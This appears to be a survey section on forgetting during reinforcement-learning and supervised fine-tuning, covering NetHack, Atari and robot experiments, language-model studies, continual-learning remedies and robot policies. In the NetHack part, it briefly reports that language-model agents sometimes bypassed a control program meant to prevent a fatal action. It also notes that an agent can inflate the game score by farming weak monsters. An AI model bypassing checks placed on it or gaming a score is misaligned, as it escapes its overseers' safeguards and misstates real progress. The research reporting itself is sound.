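Wołczyk and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with four remedies. Two of them, behavioral cloning and kickstarting, penalize KL(old‖new), as CLEAR's cloning loss does, where the old policy is the pretrained one. Behavioral cloning averages this penalty over stored states from pretraining or from the expert's games. Kickstarting, a form of distillation, averages it over the states the agent currently visits, so it needs no old data but does not directly protect skills for states the agent does not reach.

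The third remedy is EWC. The fourth, episodic memory, keeps old records in the replay buffer, so it requires an off-policy algorithm. None of the four protected the critic, because doing so had harmed learning in the earlier robot-arm experiments.

### From 5,000 to 10,000 points

In NetHack, the player descends through a dungeon that the game generates anew each time, fighting monsters and looking for food. The pretrained agent, from earlier work by Tuyls and colleagues, was a network with 33 million weights that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a bot with hand-written rules, from 115 billion recorded steps. Playing a Human Monk, one of the game's characters, it averaged 5,218 points. It rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend went much deeper, so Wołczyk and colleagues treat NetHack as a case of imperfect cloning.

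They fine-tuned it with a version of PPO and tested the final agents on 1,000 games per run.

| Agent | Score | Dungeon level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Only cloning and kickstarting improved on the pretrained agent. EWC reduced the drop but still ended below the starting score. Wołczyk and colleagues turned off a bonus for random exploration in the runs with a remedy, so those runs differ from plain fine-tuning in more than the remedy. The bonus can weaken imitated behavior, so it may account for some of the damage under plain fine-tuning.

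To test skills needed late in the game directly, the researchers let AutoAscend play to a chosen level, saved 200 such games and had the agents continue from there. On level 4, kickstarting and cloning gave consistently better results than plain fine-tuning, while EWC did better only temporarily. Cloning also kept training the agent on the expert's games in Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon with box-pushing puzzles, but kickstarting struggled to preserve that skill because the agent's own early games contained no Sokoban levels. Solving the puzzles unlocks equipment that helps later but brings no immediate reward, so the agent had little incentive to keep the skill under plain fine-tuning.

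The NetHack score is an imperfect measure of progress. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. Kickstarting improved more than the score, since the agent also explored more of the map, collected more gold and went deeper. Still, an average depth below level 3 is a small part of the game.

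Later agents have scored higher, some of them without pretraining. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, trained agents from scratch for 30 billion steps and set a new record for the Monk with an agent that switches between several learned behaviors and receives extra rewards designed by a language model. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reached 25,822 points in one game, which is not comparable with an average over thousands of games. It had a written rule and a control program to prevent it from praying at the wrong time, which had killed it earlier. Later agents sometimes bypassed the program and died that way again, so storing the lesson outside the weights did not guarantee that they used it.

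### Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

The other two experiments tested the state coverage gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, the player moves through a series of rooms. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from Room 7 onward and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Under plain fine-tuning, the agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped well before it learned to get there. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room again, but never returned to its pretrained level. Cloning and EWC both preserved the skill. Cloning also gave the highest score, while EWC learned faster than plain fine-tuning but leveled off at a lower score.

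In the robot task, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object past a wall in one episode. The pretrained agent could do the last two stages perfectly but not the first two. During plain fine-tuning, it lost both known skills and then learned the whole sequence no faster than an agent trained from scratch. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the forgetting must have come from changes to the layers the stages shared.

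With cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. Even 100 stored examples gave good performance, though performance on the known skills fell further at first. Episodic memory, which replays old records, came second and EWC third. Replay had failed badly in *Continual World* with the same algorithm, SAC. Two differences could each explain the better result in this experiment: the old records made up only a tenth of the buffer, and their rewards were still correct because they came from stages of the task the agent was still learning.

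| | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of gap | Imperfect cloning | State coverage | State coverage |
| Best remedy | Kickstarting | Cloning | Cloning |
| Second | Cloning | EWC | Episodic memory |
| Third | EWC | – | EWC |
| Kickstarting | Best | Failed | Failed |

Kickstarting failed in the last two because it also made the agent copy the pretrained policy in the early states, where that policy had never learned what to do. In NetHack, the pretrained policy was reasonable to copy from the first move, and the kickstarting penalty faded during training, which gave the agent more freedom to improve on that policy.

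Further robot experiments support the explanation that the skills decayed while the agent was not using them. When the known stages came first, plain fine-tuning did as well as the remedies. With plain fine-tuning, forward transfer to pushing past the wall was 0.18 when one new stage came before the known ones and zero when four did. With cloning, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. Making the network larger did not consistently reduce forgetting.

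### When pretraining seems not to help

In the robot task, cloning started from the same pretrained weights as plain fine-tuning and showed that they were valuable. An experimenter who saw only plain fine-tuning and training from scratch would have concluded that pretraining was useless. So a report that pretraining did not help is weak evidence about the pretrained skills unless the experimenters also tried to preserve those skills, or at least tested the agent on late states during fine-tuning.

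Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) faced the same question in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, with agents pretrained by reinforcement learning on a fixed data set. With some methods, agents trained from scratch with that data in their replay buffer learned faster than fine-tuned agents. Either pretraining had given no benefit or fine-tuning was losing it.

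They traced much of the waste to the critic. Pretraining had led it to underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, and fine-tuning used these low estimates as targets for new ones, so the underestimation spread. They fixed this by letting the pretrained policy act unchanged for 5,000 steps, then starting training on the data it collected. The fine-tuned agents then usually learned faster than agents trained from scratch, even though they used no old data. On a real robot arm, successful peg insertions rose from 13 out of 20 to all 20 within 18 minutes, while a method that trained from scratch with the old data still had none after 50 minutes.

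Zhou and colleagues also distinguish "unlearning", an early drop in performance from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", after which recovery is nearly impossible. Their agents unlearned at first but recovered quickly, so an early drop alone does not show that an agent has lost a skill. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many algorithms for this setting either get worse at first or learn slowly, sometimes with practically no improvement, so avoiding an early drop does not prove that training succeeded.

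Some pretraining is of little use, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that preserving a poor policy can hold the agent back. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), forgetting eventually drove a language model's training score to zero in every run. A KL penalty toward the original model prevented this and allowed longer training, but it barely improved final performance.

### Cloning without the old data

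Cloning did well in all three experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues because its data came from the pretrained agent or its expert. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those data are gone and the agent keeps cloning from its own new experience. Each agent had a network trained by imitation to propose actions and a critic that helped to select or improve them. Early in fine-tuning, the new experience was narrow and often poor. Imitating it made the proposals less varied, which narrowed the next round of experience and left the critic with less to learn from.

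Freezing the imitation network while the critic continued to learn worked much better than continued cloning. After a million steps, the success rate on a task with two cubes was 0.85 with the frozen network and 0.40 with continued cloning. On a soccer task for a four-legged robot, the rates were 0.71 and 0.19, respectively. Making the cloning penalty ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse.

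Freezing failed when the frozen network could represent only one cluster of actions around a single average, because the critic then had too little to choose from. Islam and colleagues also expect that a frozen network may eventually have to adapt if the environment changes a lot.

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with over a billion weights, or fine-tuning that changes only a small set of weights. Larger models are not automatically safe from forgetting. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that further training can make a model exponentially less likely to produce good answers than it was at the start, which makes learning exponentially slow. The proof assumes exact gradients, so noise from a small data sample is not the cause.

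## On-policy training and forgetting in language models

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for a new task in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reinforcement learning does far less damage to the model's other skills, and two of them traced the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained.

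On-policy data did not protect the PPO agent in the parking study from forgetting, but that agent was trained from scratch. A pretrained language model already gives some correct answers on many new tasks, and reinforcement learning can make those answers more frequent.

### How the two updates differ

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a whole answer and $\pi_\beta$ for the source of the example answers. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

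$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

and reinforcement learning minimizes

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

The answers in the second formula come from the model itself. The advantage $A$ is positive for answers that score better than the model's usual answers to the same prompt and negative for worse ones.

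A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), estimates the advantage by sampling a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

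Suppose a model answers "2 + 2" with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and "5" 60% of the time. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each answer. On average, reinforcement learning changes the score of answer $a$ in proportion to $\pi(a)\,(R(a)-\bar R)$, where $R(a)$ is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average reward, here 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning changes it in proportion to $q(a)-\pi(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the share of the example answers that are $a$. The last column is for examples that always use "four".

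| Answer | Probability | Change under reinforcement learning | Change under supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.3 | +0.18 | −0.30 |
| "four" | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.90 |
| "5" | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.60 |

Reinforcement learning raises the scores of both correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning lowers the score of "4", which was also correct. Because of the factor $\pi(a)$, reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the model already gives. An answer with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear in the samples, so its score would hardly change. This limits how far reinforcement learning moves the model, whereas supervised fine-tuning has no such limit. It also makes new behavior hard to learn through reinforcement learning unless the model already shows it occasionally.

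### *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it separately on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. For math and chemistry, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from larger models. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated tests of skills including common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

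A model trained gently forgets little but also learns little, so comparing a single run of each method could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Performance on the old tests hardly changed as models improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but it fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in math. A robot policy showed the same difference. Larger supervised models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started from higher scores but faced the same trade-off.

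To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. They then trained it further on the digits alone. One set of supervised labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. All these labels were correct, but each set trained the network toward a different policy.

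The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three quantities compare outputs on the new task.

| Quantity | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Changes in internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
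| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL(old‖new) measured on new prompts explained 0.71 of the variation in forgetting. This predictor is convenient because computing it requires no old data. The relationship is surprising, though, since a small change on new prompts does not guarantee a small change on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how one leads to the other.

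They also tested whether low divergence could reduce forgetting in supervised training. For each digit, they removed the incorrect labels from the original network's output distribution and rescaled the remaining probabilities. Supervised training on labels from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore need not cause forgetting, and how much it causes depends heavily on the choice of answers.

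### Own answers or wrong answers?

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own answers and also learns from wrong ones. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, an earlier study by Lai and colleagues had attributed reinforcement learning's reduced forgetting to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of the two differences.

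| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also stayed closer to the original model at the same accuracy.

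The two methods in the top row give similar results partly because subtracting the average reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction for a given prompt. The bottom row is more informative because wrong answers could have made a real difference there, but they did little to prevent forgetting.

### Why on-policy training stays close

In the "2 + 2" example, removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives "4" a probability of 0.75 and "four" 0.25. The new policy's divergence from the old policy, KL(new‖old), is $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$. A policy that always writes "four" has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. The rescaled policy is the closest to the old policy of all policies that are always correct.

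Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct policy under three idealized conditions: the reward is 0 or 1, the available policies form a mathematically convenient family, and each step fits the reweighted answers almost exactly. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

Reinforcement learning with ordinary gradient steps can also miss the closest solution, though it stays fairly close to the original policy. In the example, "4" is reinforced three times as strongly as "four" because it is three times as common. With very small steps, the ratio between the two has grown from 3:1 to 24:1 by the time the model reaches 99% accuracy. The divergence is then 1.02, compared with 0.86 for the closest policy with that accuracy and about 2.2 for one that writes "four" 99% of the time.

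### Gains and losses in *Retaining by Doing*

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, general knowledge, or arithmetic puzzles where the goal is to reach a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on math problems and two sets of safety questions. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model.

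Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy algorithm that does not estimate an advantage.

| Model and method | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
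| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following more than GRPO did, which may explain part of the extra forgetting it caused on that task. On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO produced far more improvement and essentially no forgetting. In a separate test of conversation, judges preferred the original Llama model's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That rate fell to zero after supervised training on arithmetic but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

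The GRPO runs in the table included a KL penalty toward the original model. Removing the penalty made little difference in most cases, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little, so Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data matter more than the penalty or the advantage estimate.

### One peak or two

Their result appears to conflict with a common intuition about KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target‖model), which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out anything in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ minimizes KL(model‖target), where the target is

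$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This direction lets the model assign little probability to parts of the target, so one might expect reinforcement learning to make it lose old behavior more easily.

Chen and colleagues modeled forgetting with bell curves on a line. The target had a large peak near −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the supervised objective caused less forgetting than the reinforcement learning objective, which matches the usual intuition. By the time the model covered 90% of the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective.

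The result changed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5. Supervised training stretched the smaller peak and drew probability away from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning moved the smaller peak to 3.5 and left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak version more realistic because a language model can produce many kinds of answer.

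However, the comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because its target contained the old peak while the supervised learner drew its data only from the new one. The formula for the target also depends on the KL penalty, which was unnecessary in most of the language model experiments. The simulation therefore shows how on-policy learning can preserve old behavior but does not fully explain why it does so without a penalty. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new peak was farther away.

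### How fresh the data must be

Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested supervised training on the model's own correct answers, collected at different times. When all the answers came from the original model, forgetting was still severe. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run also worked fairly well.

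The failure of training on the original model's answers is surprising, because correct answers sampled from that model follow exactly the rescaled distribution that is closest to it. A likely reason is that the model saw only a few samples per prompt. Repeated training on a fixed set pushes it to reproduce those answers, including their incidental wording. Fresh samples vary from round to round and reflect what the model has already learned.

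The results also weaken the case for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(old‖new) and forgetting, though pooling tasks with divergences from 0.4 to 1,255 may have lowered it. Even within a single task, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. On general knowledge, training a small Qwen model on its own old answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks, while training it on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. GRPO had both the smallest divergence, 0.4, and the smallest loss, 0.5 points.

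### How a preferred wording can cause wrong answers

In October 2026, Liang, Jin and colleagues asked in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how training on correct answers could make a model wrong about something it already knew. They analyzed a simple model that chooses between two meanings, each with several equally good wordings. The model scores each wording from the input and outputs the highest-scoring one. All tasks share the same rule for the correct meaning, so they do not conflict, but their inputs and the teacher's preferred wordings differ.

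Suppose a model gives both wordings of the correct answer to an old question a score of 1.0, and both wordings of the wrong answer 0.6. A new teacher mildly prefers one wording of the correct answer to the other, and strongly prefers one wording of the wrong answer to the other. Supervised training changes the scores to 1.1 and 0.9 for the correct answer, and to 1.3 and −0.1 for the wrong one. The average score for each answer stays the same, but a wording of the wrong answer now scores highest.

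Liang and colleagues split each update into a part that concerns meaning and a part that concerns wording. For the same model and input, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change the meaning in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning change equals the supervised change multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct meaning. If the model starts with no preference among equivalent wordings, reinforcement learning with exact gradients never creates one, whereas supervised fine-tuning learns the teacher's preference.

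They then prove that supervised training can damage a model's perfect performance on the old task, while reinforcement learning preserves it. This result requires the new inputs to have a nonzero average and the teacher's preference to be stronger for one meaning than for the other. In simulations where each update averaged over many inputs, the difference disappeared when the inputs averaged zero or the teacher had no preference. With small samples, reinforcement learning also made some errors, though fewer than supervised fine-tuning.

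The proof covers only a limited period of training. If supervised training continues long enough with small steps, the errors on both tasks shrink back to zero. Reinforcement learning also needs the possible answers to start out equally likely. In the "2 + 2" example, "4" was already more common than "four", and reinforcement learning strengthened that preference. The model chooses a single token at a time and its tasks share one rule, so the analysis identifies one possible cause of forgetting but doesn't show how much that cause contributes in a real language model.

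### Five vision-language tasks in sequence

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned one new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, on five tasks in a row: answering medical questions, finding the shortest path through a grid, solving math problems, reassembling cut-up pictures and reading financial charts. Luo and colleagues chose data sets released between May and October 2025, on which the models initially did poorly, because older tests may have appeared in a model's pretraining data and so be easier to retain.

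The table gives results for the version with 4 billion weights. The first column is the average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and the second is the average accuracy on all five tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
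| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts its updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. Models trained with either method forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they still forgot a lot. The final test comes right after training on the last task, so that task cannot show any loss. Averaged over the first four tasks, backward transfer was −28.1 for supervised fine-tuning, −13.6 for GRPO and −17.7 for GSPO.

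More than half of the loss under each of these three methods came from the path-finding task. Accuracy there fell from 85.85% to 43.20% with GSPO, and from 46.14% to 15.26% with GRPO, which left the model worse than before any training. An answer counts only if every step is correct, so a small drop in accuracy per step can greatly reduce the score. On a ten-step path with independent errors, a decline from 98.5% to 92% accuracy per step would be enough to explain the drop with GSPO. The result is still a failure for anyone who needs the whole path, but it exaggerates how much the model's individual decisions changed.

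The models also lost skills they had before the sequence. On 11 outside tests, the average score fell from 59.50 to 53.09 with GRPO, 50.90 with GSPO and 44.89 with supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is confounded because the supervised model learned to answer immediately while the others reasoned step by step, which could affect both learning and forgetting. This does not undermine the main finding, since the losses under GRPO and GSPO are clear without the comparison.

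### Measuring drift on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty protects the wrong thing. It limits how much the model changes on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting comes from changes on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that a small enough change on old prompts guarantees a small loss. If $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum number of tokens in an answer and $\bar D$ the average KL(old‖new) per token, then

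$$|\text{old return} - \text{new return}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the divergence averaged over old prompts and the partial answers that the old model would write to them. If the reward is between 0 and 1, answers are 100 tokens long and $\bar D = 0.0002$, the loss is at most $\sqrt{50 \times 0.0002} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points of accuracy.

The proof adds up the divergence over all 100 tokens, which gives $100 \times 0.0002 = 0.02$ for the whole answer. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can then differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$. The average reward can therefore change by at most 0.1 times the range of the reward.

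The guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. The models in these experiments could write up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length the same divergence per token allows a loss of 0.45. A large divergence also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything. If the model starts writing "four" instead of "4", its output changes a lot but its accuracy stays the same.

A KL penalty on the current task can evidently reduce forgetting, although Luo and colleagues write that it fails to. In the model with 4 billion weights, it cut forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points with almost no effect on learning. In a model with 2 billion, it cut forgetting from 11.6 to 6.5 points, but the model learned so much less that its final accuracy was 42.32%, compared with 44.29% without the penalty.

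Luo and colleagues also misdescribe *RL's Razor* when they say it attributes reinforcement learning's low forgetting partly to the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* attributes it to sampling the model's own answers, and its GRPO runs for language models had no KL penalty. The paper also claims that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Luo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that claim when the old and new tasks differ greatly, but they did not test how well this divergence predicted forgetting in their own models.

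### Continual Policy Optimization

Their remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit drift on old tasks without storing old data. It resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it judges a weight's importance by how far the weight moved during training. After each task, CPO selects the 2.5% of weights in each part of the network that moved most and adds them to a protected set $S$. During the next task, it minimizes

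$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the weights at the end of the previous task. The method needs no extra gradients, which makes it cheap for a large model.

The reasoning is that weights that strongly affect the answers get large gradients, so they tend to move more. Luo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a weight's average squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information times another factor. Movement therefore gives a good ranking of importance if that factor does not vary too much between weights.

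CPO uses GSPO for its reinforcement learning, so GSPO is the natural baseline. CPO learned the tasks almost as well as GSPO, and its final accuracy was 11.4 points higher. In tests of which parts of CPO matter, protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.15%, barely above GSPO's 55.93%. Protecting the weights that moved most, but penalizing the square of each change, gave 57.36%.

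A squared penalty pulls less strongly on a weight the closer that weight is to its old value, so many weights can drift slightly and the effects can add up. The penalty in CPO pulls equally hard however small the change, which keeps most protected weights almost exactly where they were. Luo and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty in this comparison, so a different strength might narrow the difference.

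CPO also raised the average on the outside tests from 59.50 to 64.30, although accuracy on one test of real-world photographs fell from 68.24% to 49.41%. It helped less in the smallest model, where the average over the five tasks fell from 65.34% to 53.82% even with 10% of the weights protected. The comparison included neither replay nor the original form of elastic weight consolidation, so it does not show whether CPO is better than older methods.

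### Replaying the model's own answers

On-policy data can also come from old tasks. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed a supervised method that, like *Beyond Forgetting*, has the model answer old prompts again. After each task, the current model writes one answer to each old prompt. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones join the training data for the next task.

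They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on eight tasks, including summarizing meetings, completing computer code and simplifying German news. Without protection against forgetting, its backward transfer was −13.93 points and its final accuracy was 55.02%. The table compares replay of the original example answers with On-Policy Replay. A 10% budget means the replayed answers equal 10% of the new task's data.

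| Replay budget | Original answers: accuracy, backward transfer | Model's own answers: accuracy, backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.57, −4.27 | 65.45, −2.29 |
| 2% | 63.68, −3.89 | 65.59, −1.71 |
| 5% | 64.50, −3.53 | 65.78, −1.43 |
| 10% | 66.08, −1.37 | 65.92, −0.65 |

With a 10% budget, On-Policy Replay almost eliminated forgetting, but ordinary replay came close and had slightly higher final accuracy. On-Policy Replay had a larger advantage when the budget was small.

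Replaying the model's own answers helped only if they were good. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the lowest-scoring ones, backward transfer was −3.47, worse than with the original answers. In their summary, they attribute the benefit to on-policy data, but in discussing this test, they call the selection of good answers decisive. The second explanation fits the test better, because the test changed only which answers the model replayed.

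A version without an outside scorer keeps the answers the model is most confident in. At a 1% budget, it did about as well overall, with 65.11% accuracy, but worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model was often confident and wrong.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify the method with a bound on forgetting that depends on how much the model's outputs change on old prompts. They attribute the bound to *RL's Razor*, but that paper measured divergence on the new task and proved no such bound.

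Some of the numbers also need checking. The eight task scores for ordinary replay at a 1% budget average 65.5%, not the 62.57% in the table. Using the higher figure would remove most of the new method's lead in accuracy. The version that relies on confidence also scored exactly 2.58 points higher in a second model than in the first on each of the eight tasks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The size of the benefit is uncertain until another group repeats the experiment.

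On-Policy Replay could be useful when goals change, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Unlike CLEAR, which replays old rewards, the method scores new answers after every task. A developer could therefore update the scorer to filter out answers that suit only the old goal, but someone would first have to notice that the goal had changed.

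## Robot policies that take instructions in words

Many robot policies now build on pretrained models that handle images and text. These vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and output movements for the robot's arm and gripper. They usually learn to do this by imitating a large collection of demonstrations.

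Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLA models with reinforcement learning on one simulated task after another. They took no measures against forgetting, and the models forgot almost nothing. In *Continual World*, small robot policies fine-tuned on tasks in sequence had forgotten nearly all of the earlier ones.

### An instruction and a reward

Hu and colleagues define each task $k$ by an instruction $\ell^k$ and a reward function $r^k$ that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After $k$ tasks, the policy should have a high average return over all of them, with tasks weighted equally. While the policy learns a new task, it has no access to the data or environments of earlier ones.

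The policy $\pi(a|s,\ell)$ takes the instruction $\ell$ as an input along with the state $s$. The instruction serves the same purpose as the third input in the two-weight example of interference. A corridor robot given "go to the shelf" or "go to the dock" could learn both goals without conflict. Most of the agents in earlier sections received no such description, and some had to infer the goal.

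The models learned with GRPO, which needs some initial success to learn from, so Hu and colleagues first trained each model on a few demonstrations, in some cases only ten. They then chose tasks on which the model succeeded sometimes but not consistently. Their experiments therefore mostly test whether a robot can improve at tasks it can already do some of the time without forgetting, which is probably easier than learning entirely new ones.

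### Low-rank adaptation

Training all the weights of a VLA model is expensive, so Hu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

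For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $B(Ax)$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to 32 numbers, and $B$ turns those into the change in output. If $A$ maps an input to zero, the output stays the same, and this holds for at least 4,064 of the 4,096 independent input directions. However, inputs from old tasks do not necessarily lie in those directions.

LoRA had already shown some promise against forgetting. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hancock and colleagues found that it preserved a pretrained model's image and language abilities, which full fine-tuning often damages.

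### Eight methods compared

The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on three suites of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. In the spatial suite, the arm picks up a bowl from different places; in the object suite, it puts different groceries in a basket; and in the long-horizon suite, it does longer chores, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer. Hu and colleagues trained the model on five tasks from each suite and kept the other five for testing.

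Each cell in the table gives the average success rate at the end of training, followed by forgetting (backward transfer with the sign reversed) in percentage points.

| Method | Approach | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | No protection | 81.2 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 1.0 | 89.8 / −2.4 |
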